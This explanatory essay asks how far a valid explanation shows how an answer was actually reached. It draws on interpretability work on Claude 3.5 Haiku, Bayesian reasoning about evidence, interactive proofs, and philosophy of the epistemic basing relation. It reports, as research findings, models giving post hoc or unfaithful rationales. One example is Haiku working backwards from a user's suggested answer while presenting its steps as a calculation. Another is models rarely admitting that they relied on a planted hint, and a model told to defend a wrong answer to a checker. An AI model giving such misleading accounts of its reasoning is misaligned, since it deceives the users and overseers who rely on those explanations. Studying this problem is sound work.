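# When a valid explanation is not how the answer was reached

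## What does it mean for an explanation to be valid but not the way the answer was reached?

A rationale is a set of reasons that a person or a machine gives in support of an answer. People usually ask whether the reasons are good, which is a separate question from whether they produced the answer. A judge, a scientist or a computer program can give reasons that pass every check but played no part in reaching the answer. There is a long literature on human cases, and one of the best-documented machine cases involves the sum 36 + 59.

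Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach that method, and it does give 95. But the researchers also traced the model's internal working and found a different procedure. One part of the network estimated the total, another looked up the last digit, and combining the two gave 95.

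### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in the text so far as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), produces one more token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The program is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that turn one list into the next, by adjusting the network until it predicts text well.

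When a model answers "95" straight away, it computes the answer in its activations without writing out any steps. A model can also write out steps before its final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each written token becomes input for the tokens after it, so these steps can affect the answer. The model wrote its explanation about carrying after the 95, so the explanation was a post hoc rationale rather than a chain of thought, and it cannot have helped produce the answer. It could still be an accurate report of how the model reached 95, but that remains an open question.

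### How the researchers traced the sum

Raw activations are hard for people to interpret, so in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for part of the network from units that are easier to understand. They call these units features, and each becomes active in response to something fairly specific. To see what each feature did in arithmetic, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated it. They then drew a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the answer.

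For 36 + 59, the graph has one route for the sum's rough size, one for its last digit, and a third of intermediate precision. On the size route, features for each number's rough size feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit route, the network represents that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A lookup feature for exactly that pair then feeds "the sum ends in 5", much as a person recalls an entry from a memorised addition table.

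This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one candidate. For an estimate of 92, that candidate is 95, because 85 is seven away.

The lookup step has a mathematical explanation too. The input to a feature, f(x, y), is the sum of a separate contribution from each number and a constant. Then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) must equal f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides add up the same contributions. If a feature is active whenever the total is 5, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature would wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore cannot go from the two numbers to their sum in one step, and Ameisen and colleagues interpret the lookup features as the step in between.

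The method the model described is also correct, and it works for every pair of numbers. If the numbers are 10a + b and 10c + d, and b + d is 10 or more, their sum is 10(a + c + 1) + (b + d − 10), where the extra 1 is the carry. Here that gives 10 × 9 + 5.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference between how a model adds and how it says it adds to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do sums by whatever method improved its predictions. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

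### Why reading is not enough

Two models could both answer 95, one by carrying and the other by estimating and looking up. Both could also explain the answer by describing carrying, since both would have learned that explanation from the same human texts. Studying their words would not reveal which model had actually carried.

An intervention can test whether an explanation describes how the answer was reached, by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues tested the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the sentence. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on the ones for California, the model output "Sacramento". An internal step representing the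 state therefore helped determine the answer, although the trace also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such experiments to those in which neuroscientists alter activity in one part of a brain.

Ameisen and colleagues did the same with the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently output 98. Only the last digit changed, and the features for "near 92" hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for rough size instead, the estimate got worse but the last-digit route was unaffected. This is hard to reconcile with carrying, in which the tens column depends on the ones column. The lookup feature for "6 and 9" was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one text, the model had to supply the publication year, 1995, for volume 36 of a journal. When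 the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998.

The evidence has gaps. When the 9 was suppressed instead of the 6, the model output 91, not the 92 that the neat pattern would give, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The substitute network also reproduces the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. But the interventions took place in the original model, and other work supports the central finding that separate parts of a network handle separate aspects of a sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) located groups of neurons for individual digit positions in a wide range of models, and interventions on the units-digit group changed only the units digit.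 The interpretability company Goodfire describes another unfamiliar method in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result back to February.

### Valid, plausible and faithful

Validity, faithfulness and plausibility are different properties of a rationale. A rationale is valid if it passes the check used in its field, such as recalculation for a sum, a proof checker for a theorem or legal review for a judgment. It is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing.

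The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg, who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that NLP researchers kept conflating the two. They argued that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because the ratings measure plausibility. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to scoring explanations against reasons humans had written in advance, since a wrong answer needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

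Usefulness is no better as a test of faithfulness. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered to the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

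Validity is also separate from faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that faithfulness is different from a correct argument for the task, because the correct argument does not depend on how any model decides. Being convincing does not make an explanation valid or faithful either. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

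Leaving plausibility aside, validity and faithfulness give four combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the square root of 0.64 by way of the square root of 64, and its written steps take that route. | Claude 3.5 Haiku reports that it carried the 1 in 36 + 59. |
| **Invalid** | A pupil forgets to carry, gets 85 for 36 + 59, and explains: 6 and 9 make 15, write the 5; 3 and 5 make 8. | Claude 3.5 Haiku writes 0.8 for the cosine of 23423, having worked backwards from a hint. |

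The square-root and cosine entries both come from Lindsey and colleagues. In the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8 to reach that answer. (A calculator gives about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.) When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, the model changed its steps in the cosine problem to reach each new suggestion, but in the square-root problem it still found that the root of 64 is 8.

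The pupil, the least familiar of the four cases, gives an explanation that is wrong as arithmetic but accurate as a report, so it shows a teacher exactly which step to correct. Machines can do the same under the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. They do not strictly require sound logic, since a model can itself reason badly. Suppose a prompt asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and contains a false hint that the total is 32. A model that writes 32 and says it took the figure from the hint has honestly reported a bad reason. In experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, however, two models that had followed a planted answer acknowledged it only about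 25% and 39% of the time.

Barez and colleagues are milder about 36 + 59 itself. They class the model's account as "lossy, not false", meaning that it omits the lookup but might still be useful after further validation. That seems right for the ones digit, because the network did combine the 6 with the 9, and "6 + 9 = 15" is a fair if embellished description of that step. But it seems wrong for the tens digit, which came from an estimate of the whole total. The trace contains nothing that corresponds to a carried 1. This mixed verdict fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will fail somewhere, so researchers should ask how faithful it is and for which inputs.

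### Why science could ignore the gap

Scientists have long accepted explanations that do not describe how anyone reached the result, and most have seen no harm in this. For example, a mathematician who publishes a theorem gives the proof but leaves out the false starts, lucky guesses and analogies that led to it.

Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton set out methods meant to lead a researcher to a claim and establish it in the same process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. In the nineteenth century, a different view gained ground, in which researchers test a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with what they observe. Conceiving an idea and checking it became separate activities, and it came to seem obvious that an idea's merit does not depend on where it came from. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave these activities their current names,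 the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", as Richardson recounts in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*.

Karl Popper drew the line more sharply in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone is a question for psychology and is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. We can examine logically whether a statement can be justified and tested only after somebody has put it forward. Popper accepted that philosophers could write a "rational reconstruction" of how a scientist tested and corrected an idea, but added that it "would not describe these processes as they actually happen". In this report's terms, he wanted valid rationales from science but did not require them to be faithful.

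Reichenbach's own version of the division was less tidy than the one textbooks took from him, and *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) traces the difference. Not everyone accepted the division, and from the 1970s more philosophers argued that discovery has a structure worth studying. Norwood Russell Hanson, an earlier dissenter, had presented Johannes Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse as a model of reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, historians and philosophers now widely agree that Kepler did not reach his conclusion that way, although the conclusion was correct.

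The Kepler case shows why the gap looked harmless. The claim was about a planet, and anyone with the observations could check it without knowing what had gone on in Kepler's head. The same holds for 36 + 59, as long as the question is what the sum comes to. (How much confidence a passed check deserves is a further matter, and it depends on how often wrong answers pass as well.)

The difference between the explanation and the actual procedure matters when the question is about the person or model that gave the answer. Someone who believes the model adds by carrying will expect it to add eight-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, because carrying works column by column at any length. The traced procedure doesn't support that expectation, because it needs an estimate within 5 of the true total, which is easy to get near 92 and much harder near 92 million.

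Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case with higher stakes. A judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, which the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. The judge cannot yet check whether the prediction is right, and so must rely on the explanation.

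## How much does a valid rationale tell us about the answer, and how much about its cause?

A judge who trusts a program's explanation of a prediction concludes both that the prediction is right and that the program reached it in the way the explanation describes. A valid rationale can be strong evidence for the first conclusion but almost no evidence for the second. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A valid rationale may be hard to find for a wrong answer but easy to find for a right answer that the program reached in some other way.

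### Whether the answer is right

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 therefore means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If E is the discovery that an answer has a valid rationale, then

odds(right, given E) = odds(right) × P(E if right) / P(E if wrong)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

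Suppose 60% of a system's answers are right, and a valid rationale is available for 90% of the right ones. (These numbers, like those in the later worked examples, are illustrative.) How strongly a valid rationale indicates that an answer is right then depends on how many wrong answers have one too.

| Wrong answers with a valid rationale | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the answer is right | Probability |
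|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | unlimited | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The same rationale could appear in all three rows. In the bottom row, it passes its check but leaves the reader exactly as unsure as before. A proof checker is close to the top row, while a dispute in which competent lawyers can argue either side is nearer the bottom.

The two rates have names in the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff developed in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). A prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, tries to convince a verifier, who has little time but can ask questions. Completeness is the chance that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement. Soundness limits the risk of accepting a false one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines the soundness error, δ, as an upper limit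 on the probability that the verifier accepts a false statement, whatever strategy the prover follows. In the table, completeness is 90% and the soundness error is the figure in the left-hand column.

This kind of check works even when nobody trusts the prover. Suppose the prover claims that a large grid of numbers, C, is the product of two other grids, A and B. Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less computation. If C is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. The probability that a wrong C passes five checks, each with a fresh random column, is therefore at most 1/32, or about 3% (the soundness error). The check does not depend on whether the prover got C by multiplying, looking it up or guessing.

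Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency", and extend the theory to people who question a language model and sometimes make mistakes when checking its replies. Their example of a conference schedule shows how much work such checking can take. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and an organiser checks one at random on each pass, each pass has a 99% chance of missing a single clash. An organiser who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passes to reduce the soundness error to 5%.

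Zhang and colleagues also measured how often one language model accepted another's answers. The first model answered a question and defended its answer against challenges from the second, which then accepted or rejected it. They used the 198 difficult science questions in the GPQA Diamond test and 513 harder ones from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of initial answers that the second model accepted and the first never changed, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from those counts. The table omits a pairing that produced only eight wrong answers.

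| Answering model / checking model | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

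The ratio of 12 is rough because it rests on two wrong acceptances out of 45. The comparison between the two Claude rows is more informative. Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that Sonnet was right on GPQA Diamond but, if anything, slight evidence that it was wrong on the harder test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the checking model may lack the knowledge to test difficult claims and so challenges only those it partly understands. A check's soundness error therefore depends on the kind of question, and a good record in one field doesn't carry over to another.

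In another experiment on GPQA Diamond, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model and that it should keep the defence convincing. Both rates are lower than the 15% for sincere mistakes, probably because sincere mistakes cluster on questions that are also hard for the checker. The two rates cover only two strategies, whereas soundness requires a limit on how often wrong answers are accepted that holds for every strategy a prover might use.

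### Whether the rationale describes the cause

Now suppose the reader already knows that the answer is right, and wants to know whether the model reached it by the route in the rationale. Bayes' rule has the same form, but the rates are different:

odds(faithful, given E) = odds(faithful) × P(E if faithful) / P(E if unfaithful)

Suppose the prior probability that the model used this route is 0.3, and the rationale passes its check 95% of the time if the model used the route and 90% of the time if it did not. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.9, or 1.06, gives odds of 0.45, so a pass raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.31. The two rates are close for the same reason that 36 + 59 was misleading, which is that carrying gives 95 whether or not the model carried.

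Even a check that never passed a wrong answer (a soundness error of zero) would not change this result, because the calculation covers only right answers. A failed check is more informative here than a passed one. The rationale fails 5% of the time if it is faithful and 10% if it is not, so a failure halves the odds that it is faithful and lowers the probability to 0.18.

Cryptographers can deliberately separate evidence that an answer is true from information about how it was reached. Goldwasser and colleagues defined zero-knowledge proofs, which leave a verifier almost certain that a statement is true but reveal nothing else, including how the prover knows it.

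Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, describe a case in which the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. They trained small networks on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic that wraps round at 97, so −1 becomes 96. A network can compute the last number from the middle expression ("stepwise" reasoning) or directly from the first ("skip-step" reasoning), and both kinds of network can write the same valid chain.

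To tell stepwise networks from skip-step ones, Wang and colleagues replaced the first number of the middle expression with a random one. If 18 − 19 becomes 30 − 19, a stepwise network answers 11 and a skip-step network still answers 96. Networks trained on clean data used their written steps. When the training data contained many wrong middle steps, the networks learned to ignore those steps and work from the opening expression. So rereading a flawless chain doesn't help us judge whether a network uses its steps, but knowing about its training data can, even before any test.

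An intervention can change the odds that the model used the route in its rationale much more than a validity check can. Suppose the answer changes as the rationale predicts 90% of the time if the model used that route and 10% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and one such result raises the probability that the model used the route from 0.31 to 0.80.

### What searching does to the odds

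The arithmetic so far assumes that only one rationale was tried, but a person or program defending a wrong answer can keep trying others. If each candidate rationale passes with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A reader who sees only the successful rationale and believes the error rate is 5% will trust that rationale too much. If 60% of answers are right and 90% of right answers pass, as before, a pass on the only attempt raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.96. With up to twenty attempts, a pass raises it to only 0.70, even though a right answer is then almost certain to have a passing rationale.

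The definition of soundness already accounts for this because it covers any strategy the prover might use, including repeated attempts. With unlimited attempts, a prover in this example would almost always find a rationale that passes, so the soundness error is close to 1 rather than 0.05. Retrying helps the prover less in the grid check because the verifier picks the random column after the prover has committed to C. Requiring forty passes in a row brings the soundness error below one in a trillion, and twenty fresh attempts would raise the risk to no more than twenty in a trillion.

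Programmers who use language models often search in this way, generating programs until one passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran much more thorough tests on programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks. Programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. More attempts do not make a passing program more likely to be correct, so if a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model cannot catch up by trying more times. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for undetected bugs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. The limit does not apply to a proof checker, which they treat as never accepting an incorrect proof.

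A searcher has more options in data analysis, because many methods are defensible. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse the same survey data on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. A paragraph of instructions described some agents as favouring immigration and others as opposing it, but no agent was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

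The two camps began with nearly identical estimates. Their estimates diverged as they explored different kinds of models, and the results they chose to report widened the gap. They reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

Across this question and three others, on coffee, social media and gut bacteria, 137 of 160 reports (86%) still passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts assessed a sample of 40, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers agreed only weakly, so a different panel might have been harsher. But the AI review passed reports with opposing conclusions at rates that did not differ significantly, so the likelihood ratio between those conclusions was close to 1, and a pass was almost no evidence about which was right.

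Miao and colleagues propose correcting for this with the m-value, the probability that an analysis from the range of plausible ones would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run and log many analyses. In an earlier study of the immigration question by human research teams, 13.5% of the analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range of plausible analyses. The m-value gives the reader some idea of what the report left out, but its accuracy depends on how well the agents sample the plausible analyses, and an unusual analysis may still be the best one.

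How much to discount a selective report depends on how the speaker chose what to include. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the probability is 8/9, or 0.89. If the speaker always names three heads at random when there are at least three, it is 0.59. If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17, or 0.06.

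Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, is harsher about reasons that come after the conclusion. It describes a clever arguer who works for whichever of two box owners bids higher. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that this owner's box contains a diamond, then fills in supporting reasons above. Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion is evidence only of who bid more, and that no reasons added later can change that. He is right about the choice of conclusion, but the reasons can themselves be evidence. If nobody could make a good case for an empty box, a good case would be evidence that a box contained the diamond, no matter who had paid for it. Yudkowsky himself warns against ignoring an argument merely because somebody selected it.

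### Why the cause matters when the answer is right

The cause of a right answer matters to anyone who will rely on the same system again, just as the model's method of adding matters for longer sums. Suppose a bank's software follows one of two rules. The income rule approves anyone whose monthly income is at least three times the repayment, and the postcode rule approves anyone who lives in certain postcodes. Ana earns 4,000 a month, would repay 1,000 a month and lives in one of those postcodes, so she gets a loan under either rule. A letter that justifies the loan by her income is accurate whichever rule the software follows. Ben has the same income and repayment but lives elsewhere, so he gets a loan only under the income rule. Checking Ana's letter would not show whether the bank will approve him.

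*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the language model GPT-5.2. A car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle fits only the first choice, while a preference for sparing women fits both, although two answers are too few to establish that preference.

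Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They asked other models to predict a model's answer to a related question, with and without its explanation of the original answer, and calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations is the share of the predicting models' errors that they remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, so they contain some information about how a model decides. But 5% to 15% of models' own explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

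Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they too test explanations on altered inputs. In one of their cases, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by a parameter called "max", rounds down and adds another called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, the program returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts.

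One explanation was that the parameter names caused the error, since "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. This is strong evidence that the names mattered. Karvonen and colleagues still do not treat explanations from such experiments as the full truth, because the explanations may leave out other causes.

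### What a post hoc rationale still teaches

We can learn more from a rationale than that the answer is right, even if the rationale played no part in producing the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of somebody who claims that a network of points has a round trip visiting every point exactly once. The simplest proof is to show the trip. Anyone who follows it learns a route as well as the truth of the claim, even if the person who made the claim found that route by luck.

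The account of carrying in 36 + 59 supports the answer 95 with a method that readers can reuse. They can also locate a mistake by checking the 15 in the ones column and the 9 in the tens column separately, which they can't do with a bare "95". In Zhang and colleagues' conference schedule, an organiser who asks about one speaker may find a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. That overlap is enough to reject the claim that the schedule has no conflicts.

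A reader who works through the carrying in the model's explanation can believe the answer is 95 on that basis, even though the model reached 95 another way.

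## Must a belief rest on its good reason to count as knowledge?

A valid rationale can give its reader knowledge even if the person who offered it believed the conclusion for some other reason. It is harder to say whether that person also knows the conclusion. Most philosophers hold that a belief is justified only if it rests on a good reason, but they disagree about what it takes for a belief to rest on a reason.

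Suppose Sam has seen a reliable forecast that gives a 95% chance of rain. She doesn't trust forecasts, but she believes it will rain because she woke up feeling sure of it. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, use cases like this to separate two kinds of justification. The claim that it will rain is propositionally justified for Sam, because she has a good reason to believe it, but her belief is not doxastically justified, because she doesn't hold it for that reason. If she trusted the forecast and expected rain because of it, she would have both kinds.

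In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The reasons need not be good ones. If Sam expects rain this week because she read it in her horoscope, her belief is based on the horoscope just as fully as it could have been based on a weather forecast.

### Having a reason and acting for it

The philosopher Donald Davidson made a parallel point about action in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that a reason for acting combines a desire, or some other favourable attitude, with a belief that the action will serve it. Someone can have such a reason and perform the action, yet it may "not be the reason why he did it". For example, a man might want to lose weight and think exercise would help, but exercise only because he is meeting a friend at the gym. Davidson argued that the reason must also cause the action, so the man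 exercises to lose weight only if that desire and belief cause him to exercise.

Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. One argument was that giving a driver's reason for raising an arm redescribes the movement as signalling a turn, whereas a cause has to be separate from its effect. Davidson replied that people often describe an event by its cause, as when they call an injury a burn. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with making the causal view dominant again, although Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, complains that his answer obscured the place of the agent's own reasons.

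### Lehrer's superstitious lawyer

In 1971, Keith Lehrer published a case meant to show that the causal view fails for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it at length. In the case, evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone assumes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and when a reading indicates that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, the lawyer believes it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence of that murder. He understands the reasoning and recognises that it is conclusive.

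The reasoning nevertheless neither produced the lawyer's belief nor sustains it. The murders were so horrific that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. Only his faith in the cards, not the reasoning, can overcome that desire. Without the cards, he would go back to thinking his client guilty. Lehrer still held that the reasoning gives him knowledge.

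The reasoning is also the only good reason the lawyer has. If he knows, and knowledge requires a belief that rests on a good reason, then a belief can rest on a reason that does nothing to cause it. In 1979, Alvin Goldman rejected the claim that the lawyer knows. He wrote that the more clearly he imagined the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, the more wrong it seemed to say that the lawyer knew.

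The main accounts of the basing relation divide over the case.

| Account | A belief rests on a reason if | Does the lawyer's belief rest on the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | the reason produces or sustains the belief in the right way | No |
| Counterfactual | the reason causes the belief, or would have done so without the actual causes | Yes |
| Doxastic | the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief | Yes |
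| Dispositional | the person is disposed to give up the belief on losing the reason | No |

### Causal accounts

In Paul Moser's 1989 version, believing the reason must sustain the belief, and so must an association between the two. The association requires that the person has at some point been directly aware that the reason supports the belief, and would turn to that reason if asked for evidence. The lawyer may well have this association, but something else sustains his belief.

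Moser adds that the sustaining must happen in a "nondeviant manner", and the main difficulty is saying what that means. Alvin Plantinga imagined suddenly seeing a woman called Sylvia, being so rattled that he dropped his tea, and scalding his leg. His belief that he saw Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurt, but it was not his evidence for it. Davidson came to see the same problem in his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope might want to be rid of the weight and know that loosening his grip would do it. If that thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, his desire and belief have caused what they would justify, but he has not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out what kind of causing is required.

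Among later philosophers, Kevin McCain holds that a belief rests only on reasons that directly cause it. He identifies these by asking whether an intervention on the reason would change the belief while other causally relevant events are set aside. The pain directly causes the belief about the leg, so the part Sylvia played does not count. But on this view, a belief reached through a chain of inference does not rest on the earlier steps. If Sally infers q from p and then t from q, her belief in t rests on q but not on p. McCain accepts this and says that her belief in t still depends on p. Similarly, someone who works through a forty-step proof has a belief that depends on the axioms but rests only on the last few lines.

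Ru Ye proposes instead that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. Nobody thinks that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg, so this condition also gives the right result in Plantinga's example. A case from Ram Neta, which Bondy and Carter discuss, is more of a problem. Roderick, a philosopher on his deathbed, thinks that his life had no value apart from his solution to a famous problem. A visitor proves that the solution fails. Roderick believes that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He falls into despair as a result, and the despair makes him believe the conclusion. His belief seems to meet Ye's condition even though he did not infer it from the failure.

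None of these repairs helps the lawyer, because all of them still require the reason to be a cause.

### Counterfactual accounts

Marshall Swain wanted to keep the link with causation and still agree with Lehrer. On his account, a belief can also rest on a reason that did not cause it but would have if the actual causes had been absent, the reason and the belief had still been present, and as little else as possible had changed.

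For the lawyer, this means imagining that there was no card reading but that he still understands the reasoning and believes his client is innocent. We must then also imagine him without the desire to see one killer blamed for all eight murders, because without the cards that desire would have prevented the belief. With nothing to block it, the reasoning would have caused the belief, so on Swain's account the belief rests on the reasoning.

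Joseph Tolliver objects with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum and finds that it is one metre long. She then calculates that a full swing takes about two seconds, using the formula T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the time of a full swing, L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Her belief about the time rests on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But if she had never measured the pendulum and had somehow held both beliefs anyway, her belief about the time would have led her to the length. Swain's test therefore counts each belief as a basis for the other. A defender could exclude cases where the student has to make a new inference, but would then need a rule about which inferences are allowed.

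Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, adds a case in which the lawyer rejects the conclusive argument, which is that her client could not have obtained the eighth murder weapon. The cards persuade her that he is innocent purely because of his character, so she dismisses the argument and decides that he did obtain the weapon. Without the cards, she would have had no such doubts and the argument would have convinced her. Swain's test therefore implies that her belief in his innocence rests on an argument she rejects. The test seems to measure what would have convinced her in other circumstances, which is a poor guide to what she is relying on now.

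### Doxastic accounts

The doubtful lawyer is not a counterexample to a doxastic account, on which a belief rests on whatever the believer takes to be a good reason for it. On this account, her belief doesn't rest on the argument because she thinks the argument is bad, while Lehrer's original lawyer's belief does because he thinks it is good.

But people can be wrong about which of their beliefs rest on which others. In one example, Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes everything its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor announces that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be strange if all his beliefs, including those about the weather and his shoe size, now rested on his belief in God. The account may also demand too much, since a young child can believe things for reasons without knowing what a good reason is. Korcz gives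 another example, in which subliminal messages lead drinkers in a bar to believe that it sells hot pretzels. The drinkers might respond to such messages reliably enough to know about the pretzels, but they could not name the messages as their reason.

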